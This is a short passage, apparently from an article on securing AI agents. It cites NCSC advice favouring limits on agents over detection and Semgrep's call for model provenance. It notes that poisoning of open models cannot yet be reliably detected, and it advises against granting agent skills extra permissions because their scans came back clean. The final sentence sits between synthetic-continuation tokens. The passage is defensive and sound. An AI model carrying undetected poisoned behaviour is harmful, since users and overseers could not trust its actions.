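Some official advice, such as David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, also prioritises limiting agents over detection. Semgrep calls for independent auditors and provenance standards for models. It says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model, but also that nobody has a reliable way to detect such poisoning.

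A company can keep most of the benefit of scanning and avoid much of the false confidence by using scans to block skills, but never granting a skill more permissions because its scan was clean.
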